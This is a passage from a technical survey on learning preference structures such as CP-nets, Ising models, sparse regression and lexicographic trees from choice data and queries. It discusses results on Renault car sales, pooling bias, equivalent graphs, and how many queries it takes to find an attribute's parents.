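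The right triple is easy to recognise once the computer checks it. Under the logit choice model, the product x₁x₂x₃ is +1 in 88% of purchases, while the product for any other triple is +1 in half of them. With 100 purchases, the chance that any of the 4,059 wrong triples has a product of +1 in 75 or more is about one in 900. So 100 purchases are enough to identify the right triple, and the difficulty is the number of triples to check. For a parity over ten options, there would be about 30 million groups to check.

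### Why pairs are easier

A field in which attributes interact only in pairs is called *pairwise*, or an *Ising model* if every attribute has two values. Attributes that interact are called neighbours. Before 2014, it wasn't known whether one could find the structure of such a field without trying every possible set of neighbours for each attribute, which takes about pᵈ steps for p attributes with at most d neighbours each. Bresler (2014), in *Efficiently learning Ising models on arbitrary graphs*, proved that a greedy method needs only about p² steps. For 1,000 attributes with up to five neighbours each, pᵈ is 10¹⁵ and p² is one million, although Bresler's p² is multiplied by a constant that grows extremely fast with d.

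Two neighbours can look unrelated if indirect effects through other attributes cancel out their interaction, and two attributes that don't interact can be more strongly correlated than two that do. A greedy method can still work because, as Bresler proves, the effects can't all cancel at once. Every attribute that has neighbours shares a substantial amount of information with at least one of them, and this remains true after accounting for any neighbours already found. The parity example lacks this property because no two of its three options carry any information about each other.

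To find the neighbours of one attribute, Bresler's method works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Add the attribute with the most influence on the target, given those already on the list.
3. Repeat until no remaining attribute has much influence.
4. Remove the attributes that have no influence once the rest of the list is taken into account.

The list can't grow long, because each addition reduces the remaining uncertainty about the target by at least a fixed amount, and a two-valued target has at most one bit of uncertainty to begin with. Some attributes will be added by mistake, but the last step removes them.

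*Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017) introduced the *Sparsitron*, which also takes about n² steps for each record, where n is the number of attributes. It learns to predict each attribute from the others by weighted voting. To predict one car option, the method starts by giving every other option two equally weighted votes, one for "the same" and one for "the opposite". After each recorded purchase, it lowers the weight of votes that pushed the prediction the wrong way relative to the others. The weights of options that don't interact with the predicted option shrink toward zero, and the remaining weights approach the true strengths of the interactions.

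### Decisive people are harder to learn from

The number of records these methods need grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes, but exponentially with the strength of the interactions. Papers by Bresler and by Klivans and Meka both cite a proof by Santhanam and Wainwright that no method can avoid this exponential growth.

Klivans and Meka measure strength by the *width* λ, the largest total size of the terms that involve any one attribute. Whatever values the other attributes have, each attribute takes its less likely value with probability at least ½e^(−2λ). This bound is 6.8% for a width of 1 but only 0.12% for a width of 3. Doubling every utility doubles the width, so a buyer who chooses very consistently may provide less information about structure per purchase than a slightly erratic one, because the consistent buyer's purchases vary too little.

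### The cost of larger groups

Klivans and Meka extend their method to fields with groups of up to t attributes by using products of attributes as predictors, along with single attributes. In the parity example, the candidate predictors of x₁ are the values of the 29 other attributes and their 406 pairwise products. One of these products, x₂x₃, predicts x₁ correctly 88% of the time. For groups of up to five, there would be 27,840 values and products to consider for each attribute.

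The time per record is proportional to nᵗ, where t is the largest group size. Earlier methods took time that grew as n to a power proportional to d, the largest number of neighbours. The new method is therefore faster when an attribute belongs to many small groups. The number of records needed still grows only with log n, as long as the strength and size of the groups stay fixed and the interactions to be found aren't too weak.

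The evidence that the exponent must grow with t comes from *learning sparse parities with noise*. In this problem, each record is a random string of +1s and −1s with a label. The label usually equals the product of the same t entries in each string but is sometimes wrong, and the task is to find those entries. Despite much effort, computer scientists have found no fast method for this. Klivans and Meka use an argument by Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah to show that a much faster way to learn Markov random fields would solve the parity problem much faster too.

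It may be hard to do much better than n² steps. If a field has just one interacting pair, finding it is essentially the *light bulb problem*, in which n bulbs flicker at random and two of them tend to flicker together. The best method that Klivans and Meka cite for this problem takes about n^1.62 steps.

The search for parents in a CP-net was slow for the same reason.

### Sparse regression

Analysts often look for interactions with *sparse regression*. They include a coefficient for every candidate group and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This L1 penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the groups with nonzero coefficients form the estimated structure.

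Suppose the original diner rates all eight meals. Apart from the constant, there are seven possible coefficients, and the true values are 1 for m, 0.5 for mw, 0.25 for d and zero for the other four. Errors in the ratings might give one of those four an estimate of 0.05. In this simple case, the penalty moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. A shift of 0.1 removes the false 0.05 and leaves the true coefficients at about 0.9, 0.4 and 0.15. A shift of 0.3 would also remove the dessert coefficient. Analysts usually choose the size of the penalty by testing how well the model predicts ratings it wasn't fitted to.

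Sparse regression assumes that few groups matter and that the right ones are among the candidates. It may also fail when the candidates are too strongly correlated. If most buyers who choose leather seats also choose a sunroof, the regression may pick the wrong one. For pairwise fields, the standard version uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict each attribute from all the others. Bresler cites a proof by Bento and Montanari that this method fails on some simple fields in which distant attributes remain strongly correlated. Other methods avoid this problem. Vuffray, Misra and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Screening*, prove that minimising a different convex function, also with a penalty, recovers the graph of an Ising model from nearly the fewest records possible.

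Researchers have also looked for groups in utilities that people state directly. Many medical centres collect databases of patients' utility functions, and *Utilities as Random Variables* (2013) proposes finding a decomposition that fits them statistically.

Herin and colleagues apply sparse regression to overall ratings and allow groups of attributes of any size. Their simulations with ten attributes had 1,023 candidate groups and only 140 ratings. When the true utility had groups of up to five attributes, the largest group found had 4.2 attributes on average, and about 16% of the groups selected were not part of any true group.

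The method's benefit varied a lot across six real data sets with four to seven attributes. On one set of judgements about job applicants, its average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a model with all single attributes and pairs, and 0.20 for an additive model. On another set of ratings of job candidates, a plain linear regression did slightly better than any model with interactions. Without a limit on group size, the method couldn't handle 30 attributes, because there would be more than a billion candidate groups.

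### Structure in economic models of choice

Economists often ask whether a group of attributes is *weakly separable*, their term for preferentially independent of the rest. For example, a shopper's food preferences are weakly separable if their ranking of food baskets doesn't depend on which clothes they buy.

Single attributes can pass this test when larger groups fail it. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a school that ranks students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages:

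| Mathematics | Preferred student | Other student |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Physics 90, languages 60 | Physics 60, languages 90 |
| 80 | Physics 60, languages 90 | Physics 90, languages 60 |

The school wants students to be good at one science, so physics matters more when the mathematics mark is low. A higher mark in any subject is always better, so each subject is separable on its own. Physics and languages together are not separable, because changing the mathematics mark reverses the school's preference between a student who is better at physics and one who is better at languages. Even error-free swaps could not reveal this, since each swap changes only one mark. A CP-net learned from them would have no arrows. The analyst needs comparisons in which one student is better at physics and the other at languages.

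Another kind of structure is similarity among the options. The plain logit model assumes that if an option disappears, the people who would have chosen it divide among the remaining options in proportion to how popular those options already are. Suppose a third of diners order salmon, a third trout and a third steak. If the trout runs out, the model predicts that half of all diners will order salmon and half steak, although most trout eaters would probably switch to salmon. A *nested logit* model corrects this by grouping similar options, such as salmon and trout, in the same nest.

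The analyst normally chooses the nests in advance. Learning them from data means searching through all the ways to divide the options into groups. There are 52 ways to divide five options, 115,975 for ten and about 1.4 billion for fifteen, even without nests inside other nests.

The analyst usually chooses the interactions in logit models too. In *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2026) learn a graph and a logit model of travel choices together, using continuous optimisation like that in NOTEARS. However, the graph describes how travellers' characteristics depend on each other, such as how having a driving licence affects car ownership. It doesn't directly record which features of a bus or train journey interact in a traveller's preferences. The graph does affect the utility, because the model multiplies each characteristic by a weighted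 sum of its parents in the graph and uses the result as an extra term. This assumes that characteristics which predict each other are also the ones that interact in their effect on choices, which needn't be true.

The graph's main purpose is to predict the effects of policies. If incomes rise, for instance, the model can also adjust car ownership before it predicts how people will travel. The graph made little difference to the accuracy of ordinary predictions. On 5,178 choices from a survey of commuters in Seoul, the model predicted 58.4% correctly, compared with 58.3% for a plain logit model with hand-chosen interactions and 59.3% for a neural network. On 81,086 recorded trips in London, the figures were 74.2%, 74.0% and 74.6%, respectively.

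## How well does structure search work on real records of choices?

Finding the CP-net that best fits a set of sales records is NP-complete, but Gimenez and Mengin showed that a simple search can find nets that predict a buyer's next choice about nine times in ten. They tested it on three sales histories from the car maker Renault. But a net that predicts well may still have the wrong arrows. In simulations, where researchers know the true net, a learned net can contradict almost none of a person's preferences and still predict only a third of them.

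### Describing sales briefly

Sales records contain no rejected options, so a learner can't test a CP-net by checking whether it ranks the chosen option above a rejected one. In *Conditionally Acyclic CO-Networks for Efficient Preferential Optimization*, Gimenez and Mengin propose testing the net by how briefly it can describe what people bought.

If a buyer fixes the values of some attributes, an acyclic CP-net determines the best way to fill in the rest. The *code* of an option is the smallest set of values for which that option is the best completion. These are some codes for the diner who prefers fish to meat, cake to fruit, white wine with fish and red wine with meat:

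| Meal | Code | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, white, cake | (empty) | 0 |
| Fish, red, cake | red | 1 |
| Meat, red, cake | meat | 1 |
| Meat, white, cake | meat, white | 2 |
| Meat, white, fruit | meat, white, fruit | 3 |

The third meal can be coded as just "meat" because red wine and cake are the best choices once the main course is meat. A code's length is the number of attributes whose value isn't the one the net's tables rank first. If people buy what they like more often than what they don't, a good CP-net gives short codes to the most common purchases.

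Gimenez and Mengin prove that every option has exactly one shortest code if the net is acyclic. If the net has a cycle, an option can have more than one. For example, if a diner only wants the wine to match the food, "meat" and "red" are both shortest codes for meat with red wine.

An arrow is useful if it shortens the codes. In the restaurant's earlier records of 100 meals, 67 had white wine and 33 had red. Without arrows, the net ranks white first, so 33 codes include "red". With an arrow from main course to wine, only 27 codes include a wine (24 for fish with red and 3 for meat with white). An arrow shortens codes only if the most common value differs between rows. If diners chose white 90% of the time with fish and 60% with meat, the arrow would improve the likelihood of a Bayesian network but wouldn't shorten any code.

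Gimenez and Mengin score nets by the *minimum description length* principle. The score is the number of bits needed to write down the net plus the number needed to encode every sale, and the best net has the lowest score. Like BIC, it penalises extra arrows.

The penalty for adding an arrow is small when there are many sales. For a car with 48 two-valued attributes, listing every value takes 48 bits, a code with three values takes about 19, and a code with two takes about 14. Giving an attribute its first parent adds about 8 bits to the description of the net, so the arrow shortens the total description if it reduces the codes of just two cars from three values to two. In a history of 27,000 sales, some arrows could do that by chance, especially if one of the new rows covers few cars.

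### The search and its limits

Filling in the tables is easy. In each row, the learner puts the most common value first, then the next most common, and so on. The arrows require a search, and Gimenez and Mengin use hill climbing:

1. Start with a CP-net, such as one without arrows.
2. Consider every net that differs from it by adding, deleting or reversing one arrow, and discard those with cycles.
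3. Refit the tables that have changed, and compute each net's score.
4. Move to the net with the best score, and repeat until no change improves it.

With 87 attributes, each step considers at most about 7,500 nets. Like other uphill searches, this one may get stuck before it reaches the best net. A *tabu list*, which typically forbids undoing recent moves, can help it escape.

Gimenez and Mengin's logarithmic bound on the amount of data works as follows. Suppose there are n attributes with at most d values and at most k parents each. To be confident, with probability 1 − δ, that the best net for the records has an average code length close to that of the true net, the number of sales needed is at most proportional to

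(d²ᵏ / ε²) × [ln(1/δ) + k ln d + k ln(n + 1)]

where ε is the allowed difference in average code length, as a fraction of n. For two-valued attributes with at most two parents and 95% confidence, going from 44 attributes to 87 raises this bound by only about 11%. Allowing a third parent raises it more than fivefold.

That guarantee applies only to the net with the shortest average code, and finding this net is the NP-complete part. The difficulty comes from the ban on cycles, as it does for Bayesian networks. The proof encodes a feedback arc set problem in artificial sales records, with one extra attribute and three extra sales for each arrow.

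### Predicting car sales

Each Renault dataset lists the cars of one model sold over twelve months, with no information about the buyers. Gimenez and Mengin learned from 80% of the cars and tested on the rest by simulating an online configurator. For each test car, they put the attributes in a random order. The model recommended a value for the first attribute, the simulation then set it to the value the buyer had really chosen, and the model went on to the next. They repeated this with 100 random orders per car. The table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the buyer's choice:

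| | "Small" | "Medium" | "Big" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 48 | 44 | 87 |
| Cars sold | 27,088 | 14,786 | 17,715 |
| CP-net from direct search | 84.7% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| CP-net converted from a Bayesian network | 84.8% | 87.1% | 90.1% |
| Converted CP-net, improved by search | 85.4% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| Three CP-nets, one per cluster of cars | 88.4% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

The converted nets come from a method that Khoshkangini and colleagues proposed in 2018, which learns a Bayesian network, keeps its arrows and replaces each row of probabilities with an ordering of the values from most to least probable. Gimenez and Mengin found this nearly as accurate as searching for a CP-net directly, although they know of no link between code length and the likelihood-based scores used to learn Bayesian networks. They conclude that converting a network and then improving the result seems the most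 effective approach, but direct search did slightly better on the dataset with the most attributes.

Clustering made a bigger difference. A standard clustering method divided the cars into three groups by similarity, and the search learned a CP-net for each group. On the "small" dataset, this removed about a quarter of the wrong recommendations.

With three nets, the configurator must also choose which one to use for a partly configured car. The most accurate rule was to choose the net whose best completion had the shortest code, meaning the one that needs the fewest exceptions to explain the choices so far. Picking one of the three at random gave accuracies of 63.4%, 69.6% and 75.4%, far below those of a single net for everyone. The groups of cars therefore differ a lot, and a net learned from one group can predict choices in another poorly.

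### Why Bayesian networks predicted better but took longer

Bayesian networks were more accurate than any of the CP-nets on the "small" and "medium" datasets, and came close to the upper bound on accuracy that Gimenez and Mengin computed. They suspect that CP-nets do worse because acyclic CP-nets aren't expressive enough.

Suppose a restaurant pools the orders of 100 diners: 50 had fish with white wine, 40 had meat with red, 5 had fish with red and 5 had meat with white. An acyclic CP-net can have an arrow from main course to wine or from wine to main course, but not both. With the first arrow, it recommends red wine to diners who order meat, which is right for 40 of the 45. But if a diner orders red wine first, it recommends fish, which only 5 of the 45 diners with red wine had. It does this because fish is the more popular main course overall and wine isn't a parent of main course. A Bayesian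 network with the same arrow would recommend meat, because it can work out the probability of each main course given the wine.

If the diner chooses the main course first half the time and the wine first the other half, the models are correct this often:

| Model | First choice | Wine, given main course | Main course, given wine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-net without arrows | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55.0% |
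| CP-net, arrow from main course to wine | 55% | 90% | 55% | 63.8% |
| CP-net, arrow from wine to main course | 55% | 55% | 90% | 63.8% |
| Two CP-nets, one per cluster | 55% | 90% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Bayesian network, either arrow | 55% | 90% | 90% | 72.5% |

Learning a separate CP-net for each cluster recovers what a single CP-net loses. Suppose one cluster's net ranks fish and white wine first, the other's ranks meat and red wine first, and neither net has arrows. Once a diner has ordered red wine, the best completion is fish in the first net, with the code "red", and meat in the second, with an empty code. The restaurant therefore uses the second net and recommends meat.

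Bayesian networks took up to a hundred times as long as CP-nets to make recommendations. To recommend a value, Gimenez and Mengin use the Bayesian network to find the most probable completion of the whole car, which is NP-hard. If 40 two-valued attributes are still open, there are about a trillion completions. Good algorithms don't check them one by one but can still be slow if many attributes are connected. A CP-net requires only a single pass through the attributes, parents before children.

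On the "big" dataset, the test of the Bayesian network hadn't finished after 72 hours, while the CP-nets took less than 3 milliseconds per recommendation, even with clusters. Part of this gap probably comes from the software, because the Python library offered only one exact algorithm for the Bayesian network, and faster ones exist.

Allowing some cycles could also narrow the gap in accuracy. Gimenez and Mengin show that codes still work for *conditionally acyclic* nets, in which arrows may form a cycle as long as they are never all active at once. For example, a diner might choose the dessert to suit the wine when eating fish, but the wine to suit the dessert when eating meat. The graph then has arrows in both directions between wine and dessert, but only one of them matters once the diner has chosen the main course.

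### Lexicographic preference trees

Researchers have also learned *lexicographic preference trees* from the Renault sales. These trees rank attributes by importance and compare two options on the most important attribute on which they differ. If the main course matters most, a diner who prefers fish takes any fish meal over any meat meal, however bad the wine. In a tree with branches, the values of the more important attributes can affect how the remaining attributes are ranked and which of their values are preferred. Both kinds of tree rank every pair of options, which a CP-net usually doesn't.

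The simplest trees are *linear*, with one order of importance for the attributes and one preferred order of values for each attribute. Fargier and colleagues prove that, for two-valued attributes, sorting the attributes by how often their most common value occurs, highest first, is enough to find the linear tree that gives the recorded sales the best average rank. If 88% of meals have fish, 67% have white wine and 62% have cake, the order is main course, wine, dessert. This works because how often a value occurs doesn't depend on its attribute's place in the order. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, prove that the number of sales needed to learn a lexicographic tree grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes.

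For trees with branches, Fargier and colleagues use a greedy method that starts from the most important attribute and stops branching when too few sales remain. On the "small" Renault dataset, it predicted 78.2% of choices with a single tree and one attribute at each node. With three clusters and up to three attributes at each node, accuracy rose to 88.0%. Larger nodes also shrank the model from about 2,300 nodes to 90. Accuracy fell with five clusters because each had fewer sales to learn from.

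The 88.0% isn't directly comparable with the CP-nets' 88.4%, because the two tests divided the data differently. When Gimenez and Mengin tested both models the same way, CP-nets predicted better. They attribute this mainly to the trees' assumption that no number of less important advantages can outweigh a more important one. That assumption may be roughly true of one buyer but is less likely to hold for a whole group.

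### When the true net is known

Nobody knows the true preferences of Renault's customers, so only simulations can show whether a search recovers the preferences behind a set of choices. The simulations below generate a CP-net, use it to produce choices, and then run a search on those choices to try to recover it.

*Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices* (Siler, 2017) assumes that people always choose the best option available. So if a pizzeria has run out of pepperoni and a customer orders a mushroom pizza, that must be the customer's favourite pizza without pepperoni. Like the algorithm of Dimopoulos and colleagues, Siler's adds attributes one at a time. It accepts a set of parents for an attribute if, for each combination of the parents' values, the customer always chose the same value of the attribute whenever it was free.

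If the number of parents per variable has a fixed limit, Siler's algorithm runs in polynomial time and always finds a CP-net that fits the choices, provided one exists. Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm has no such guarantee for general comparisons, which can require slow dominance queries. But a single inconsistent choice can make Siler's algorithm fail.

Siler tested the algorithm on 100 simulated users with ten attributes each. With only a few choices, the learned nets were mostly worse than randomly generated ones. With 80 choices, they came close to the true nets if most of the attributes had been fixed in advance. They improved more slowly if users could choose almost freely, because those users kept choosing the same favourite.

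Laing (2020), in *Conditional Preference Networks*, doesn't assume that every choice is the best one, since people offered the same songs on two days may pick different ones. The method estimates how probable it is that the value each row puts first really is the more popular one, and uses hill climbing to find a net for which these probabilities are high. With up to 1,000 choices from each simulated user, the best average results were:

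| | 5 attributes | 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps on which the learned and true nets agreed | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| True preferences that the learned net also implied | 73.2% | 32.2% |
| True preferences that it contradicted | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| True preferences that it left unranked | 23.0% | 66.0% |

With ten attributes, the learned nets contradicted fewer than 2% of the true preferences, but mainly because they left two thirds of them unranked. Swaps are a stricter test because a CP-net has to rank every one. The learned nets got more than a quarter of swaps wrong, compared with half for random guessing. The nets also had few arrows, because the search started with none and usually made only one or two changes with five attributes and three or four with ten. Learning one net with ten attributes took about 24 minutes, and restarting the search from random graphs took many hours and hardly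 improved the results.

In *Learning Tree-Structured CP-nets with Local Search*, Allen, Siler and Goldsmith (2017) study noisy comparisons between pairs of options. They cite a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi and then rated them. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order. Their CP-nets allow each attribute at most one parent, which makes it quick to check which of two options a net ranks higher. The search usually makes the best single change to the net, but 30% of the time it makes a random one. When it stops improving, it starts again from a random net.

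In the simulations, between 4% and 16% of the comparisons were subject to random errors. On average, the learned nets implied at least 75% as many of the 100 comparisons as the true nets did. They also usually contradicted fewer comparisons than the true nets did. The test used the same comparisons as the search, so the learned nets had probably fitted some of the errors. A net that agrees better with noisy choices isn't necessarily closer to the person's preferences.

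### Do good predictions mean the right arrows?

The Renault results are good evidence that the attributes in the records depend on each other. Gimenez and Mengin compressed the same three datasets using nets that store only the best value in each row. When attributes have two values, these nets are equivalent to CP-nets. The 2.7-megabyte "small" dataset shrank to about 211 kilobytes using nets without arrows and to about 80 kilobytes when arrows were allowed. The improvement was similar on the other two datasets.

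Accuracy is much weaker evidence about which arrows are right. In the restaurant example, a CP-net with an arrow from main course to wine and one with the opposite arrow both score 63.8%, although they describe different preferences. Laing objects to converting Bayesian networks into CP-nets because an arrow may end up pointing the wrong way, and the converted nets' accuracy on the Renault data doesn't rule this out.

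Some of the dependencies may not come from preferences. If a manufacturer sells leather seats only with a sunroof, the two will appear together in every sales record, whatever buyers think of them. A model that learns this dependency will make better recommendations, but it will have learned how the manufacturer packages its options rather than what buyers prefer.

High accuracy can also come partly from attributes that are easy to predict. If only 5% of buyers want a tow bar, always recommending a car without one is right 95% of the time. Gimenez and Mengin's comparison didn't include a CP-net without arrows, so we can't tell how much of the 85% to 91% accuracy of single nets depends on the learned structure.

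### Why a hard problem gave good results

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. The records in the proof are designed to make the search hard, with only three sales supporting each arrow and arrows that can form many overlapping cycles. Real sales records may contain strong dependencies that are supported by thousands of sales and that a simple search can find one at a time.

A recommender also doesn't need the best net. Hill climbing, which doesn't guarantee finding the best net, was used for the Bayesian networks too. On two of the datasets their accuracy was close to the upper bound, so a perfect search could have added little there. Starting the CP-net search from a converted Bayesian network changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that many different nets predict about equally well. This result doesn't show how close any of them came to the shortest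 possible description.

Small mistakes in the structure reduce accuracy very little. If the search misses an arrow that changes the best recommendation for one of 87 attributes, and only for 1% of buyers, overall accuracy falls by at most about 0.01 percentage points. An error of that size is negligible in a car configurator, but the net is still wrong about what those buyers prefer.

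## Can observed choices settle the structure, or must people be asked?

Observed choices often can't settle the structure, even with unlimited records and computing time. Different structures can predict exactly the same choices, and some dependencies in the records come from who bought what, and when, rather than from anyone's preferences. Well-chosen questions remove most of this ambiguity and can reveal a dependency very quickly. But people have to answer them, and the meal someone says they would choose may not be the one they actually choose.

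### Orders that fit opposite arrows

Suppose 100 diners each order one meal:

| | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 3 | 27 |
| Meat | 70 | 0 |

One Bayesian network for these orders has an arrow from main course to wine. In this network, 30% of diners order fish and the rest order meat; 10% of those who order fish choose red wine, as does everyone who orders meat. Another network has the arrow reversed. In that one, 73% of diners order red wine and the rest order white; 4.1% of those who order red choose fish, as does everyone who orders white. Both networks give the same frequencies for the four combinations of main course and wine, so more records of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

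These numbers come from Bigot and colleagues' work on *probabilistic CP-nets*, which describe a population by assigning a probability to each row of a CP-net. Bigot and colleagues point out that probabilistic CP-nets with different arrows can produce the same list of sales.

Statisticians call two graphs *equivalent* if they can represent the same distributions. Two acyclic graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same *colliders*. A collider is a variable with arrows coming in from two others that are not directly connected. If main course and dessert both affect the wine but not each other, wine is a collider, and the direction of both arrows can be learned from enough data. But if main course affects wine and wine affects dessert, two other graphs fit equally well.

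The choice between equivalent graphs doesn't affect predictions from past sales, but it matters for preferences because the graphs imply different outcomes when something runs out. The 100 meals in the table could also all have come from one diner who follows the logit choice model. That diner would prefer white wine with fish, red with meat, fish with white wine and meat with red, so the CP-net would need arrows in both directions.

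| The restaurant serves only | Share ordering | Wine depends on main course | Main course depends on wine | One logit diner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wine | Fish | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Red wine | Fish | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| Fish | Red wine | 10% | 73% | 10% |
| Meat | Red wine | 100% | 73% | 100% |

Bigot and colleagues suggest asking users which main course they would prefer with each wine. If the share of users choosing each main course is the same for both wines, the preference over main courses doesn't depend on the wine. This test needs few answers. If ten diners in a row pick fish to go with white wine, the 30% model is almost certainly wrong, because under that model the chance of this result is about one in 170,000.

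When a configurator always asks for choices in the same order, Bigot and colleagues suggest assuming that preferences follow that order, which fixes the direction of every arrow. The assumption may be wrong, because a buyer can have the seats in mind while choosing the paint.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two attributes interact in a utility function can depend on the scale of the utilities. Suppose a diner's utility for a meal is its size (1 for small, 2 for large) times its quality (1 for plain, 3 for good):

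| | Plain | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 3 |
| Large | 2 | 6 |

A large portion raises the utility of a plain meal from 1 to 2 and that of a good meal from 3 to 6, so size and quality interact. Taking logarithms removes the interaction, because a large portion then adds 0.69 to either meal. Both utility functions rank the four meals in the same order, so error-free choices can't distinguish the two functions.

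If the diner makes errors, the logit choice model determines the scale of the utilities. With the original utilities, the diner picks the large portion over the small one 73% of the time when the meal is plain and 95% when it is good. With their logarithms, it is 67% for both meals.

But this result depends on the logit model being right. Suppose instead that people choose each option with probability proportional to its utility, without the exponential. The original utilities then give 67% in both cases. So two analysts could make the same predictions from the same data and still disagree about whether size and quality interact.

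Fishburn's test with gambles is another way to determine the scale, because size and quality fail the test with the original utilities and pass it with the logarithms. However, the scale that explains a person's choices between gambles may not be the one that explains how often they make errors.

A change of scale can't remove a dependency that reverses a preference. If a diner prefers white wine with fish and red with meat, the choice of wine depends on the dish on any scale. The arrows of a CP-net therefore don't depend on the scale, though the groups of a GAI utility may.

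### False dependencies from pooling people

Pooled records from many people can show a correlation between two attributes even when no individual's choice of one depends on the other. Suppose 100 diners like fish and white wine, and another 100 like meat and red wine. Each diner orders their favourite main course 90% of the time and, independently, their favourite wine 90% of the time.

| Meal | Fish-and-white diners | Meat-and-red diners | Total |
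|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, white | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| Fish, red | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Meat, white | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Meat, red | 1 | 81 | 82 |

In the pooled records, diners chose white wine with 82% of the fish and 18% of the meat. A learner would add an arrow between main course and wine, although no diner's choice of wine depends on the main course. The resulting CP-net might rank white first with fish and red first with meat. That is wrong about every diner, because the fish-and-white diners prefer white even with meat, and the meat-and-red diners prefer red even with fish.

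A waiter could use this net to recommend a wine and be right 82% of the time. The main course is a clue to what kind of diner is at the table, which is enough for recommending a wine. Each Renault sales record in the previous section lists one car and nothing about the buyer, so some of the dependencies found there may also come from differences between kinds of buyers.

Several meals from each diner would solve the problem, because each diner's own orders show no link between main course and wine. Probabilistic CP-nets don't solve it. Bigot and colleagues assume that the rows vary independently across the population, so their model can't represent correlated tastes. They leave this for future work.

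Bigot and colleagues' test for the direction of an arrow can also give the wrong answer here. If the restaurant asks all 200 diners which wine they would like with fish, and then with meat, half will choose white each time. So the wine doesn't depend on the main course. The test would give the result that the main course depends on the wine, because Bigot and colleagues assume that one of the two must depend on the other. Asking about main courses as well would show that neither does.

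The answers also depend on which diners the restaurant asks. Among diners who have already ordered meat, only 18% would choose white wine. To avoid this bias, the restaurant itself has to choose the main course specified in the question, much as a medical trial assigns treatments at random.

### Missing attributes and missing options

The table above could also describe a single diner over 200 evenings, 100 with a guest (usually fish and white wine) and 100 alone (usually meat and red). If the receipts don't mention guests, the guest's presence is a hidden variable that creates the same false link, and tracking individual customers wouldn't remove it.

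Limited availability can have the same effect, as when a manufacturer sells leather seats only with a sunroof. An analyst can correct for this by comparing each purchase only with the options on offer, but sales records alone don't show what those options were.

Asking people to choose between two stated meals avoids most of these problems. Both meals are available by assumption, the same person can answer about fish and about meat, and we can specify whether there is a guest. But a choice between two meals shows only which one the person prefers, so we still don't know the scale of the utilities.

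### Finding a parent in four questions

Questions can also save a lot of searching. Suppose a dinner has 16 attributes besides the wine, and the restaurant knows two dinners that differ in all 16. The diner wants white wine with dinner A and red with dinner B, so at least one of the 16 attributes must be a parent of wine. To find one, the restaurant describes a mixture of the two dinners and asks which wine the diner would like with it:

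| Question | Attributes as in dinner B | Answer | A parent is among attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | White | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1–12 | Red | 9–12 |
| 3 | 1–10 | White | 11–12 |
| 4 | 1–11 | Red | 11 |

The dinners in questions 3 and 4 differ only in attribute 11, and the preferred wine changes between them, so attribute 11 is a parent. Because each question halves the number of candidates, 16 attributes take four questions and 1,000 take ten.

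The method works even if attributes matter only in combination, a case where searching for parents one at a time fails. As the restaurant changes dinner A into dinner B one attribute at a time, the answer must change at some step, and the attribute changed at that step is a parent. But the restaurant first needs two dinners with different answers, and such a pair may be hard to find if the wine preference rarely reverses.

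### Watching first, then asking

Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in a paper also called *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, get these pairs by watching what people do. They combine two kinds of query from learning theory. In a *membership query*, the system asks whether the person prefers one option to another. In an *equivalence query*, it presents a whole CP-net and asks for a comparison that the net gets wrong. Nobody could check a whole net, but the system can get the same information by using its current net until the person makes a choice that contradicts it.

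In one of their examples, a robot lays out evening clothes for its owner, Susan. If Susan dislikes the outfit, she changes one item. She likes a red shirt when her jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt when they aren't, but the robot doesn't know this. One evening she swaps a white shirt for a red one, so the robot notes that she prefers red. On another evening, when her black trousers are in the wash, she swaps a red shirt for a white one. The robot now has two outfits for which Susan's shirt preferences are opposite, and it needs only two questions to find that the trousers matter.

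For a CP-net with r rows and e arrows over n two-valued attributes, the algorithm needs at most r + e corrections like Susan's, plus e × log₂ n questions (with the logarithm rounded up). Susan's net has six rows, two arrows and six attributes, so it needs at most eight corrections and six questions. A net with 20 rows and 10 arrows over 1,000 attributes needs at most 30 corrections and 100 questions. Attributes that don't matter to the person add almost nothing to these totals.

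Koriche and Zanuttini also prove that corrections alone are not enough. In their proof, the preference over one attribute reverses only when about log₂ n others all have particular values. With 1,024 attributes, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten parents. Even if the learner can propose nets with up to a million rows, each proposal can be met with a correction that rules out fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of these sets. Real corrections may rule out more than these worst-case ones. If the number of parents has a small fixed limit, a computer can still try every set, as Dimopoulos and colleagues' algorithm does.

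### Asking without watching

Alanazi and colleagues doubt that watching a person's choices can replace equivalence queries in practice. A shop needs to identify the best product for a customer, and it has no reason to keep guessing which of two arbitrary products the customer prefers. This objection doesn't apply to Susan's robot, because she corrects one item at a time. A shopper who ignores a recommendation and buys something quite different gives a correction that is much harder to use. Koriche and Zanuttini can handle such corrections only when each attribute has at most one parent.

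Alanazi and colleagues therefore learn CP-nets from membership queries alone. If each attribute has at most one parent, two questions are enough to test whether an attribute has a parent. The learner asks which wine the person prefers with one dinner, then asks again with every other attribute of the dinner changed. If the answer stays the same, wine has no parent. If it changes, the learner finds the parent by repeatedly halving the set of candidates. For n two-valued attributes and e arrows, this takes at most 2n + e × log₂ n questions. With 16 attributes and the maximum of 15 arrows, that is 92 questions, out of 524,288 possible swaps.

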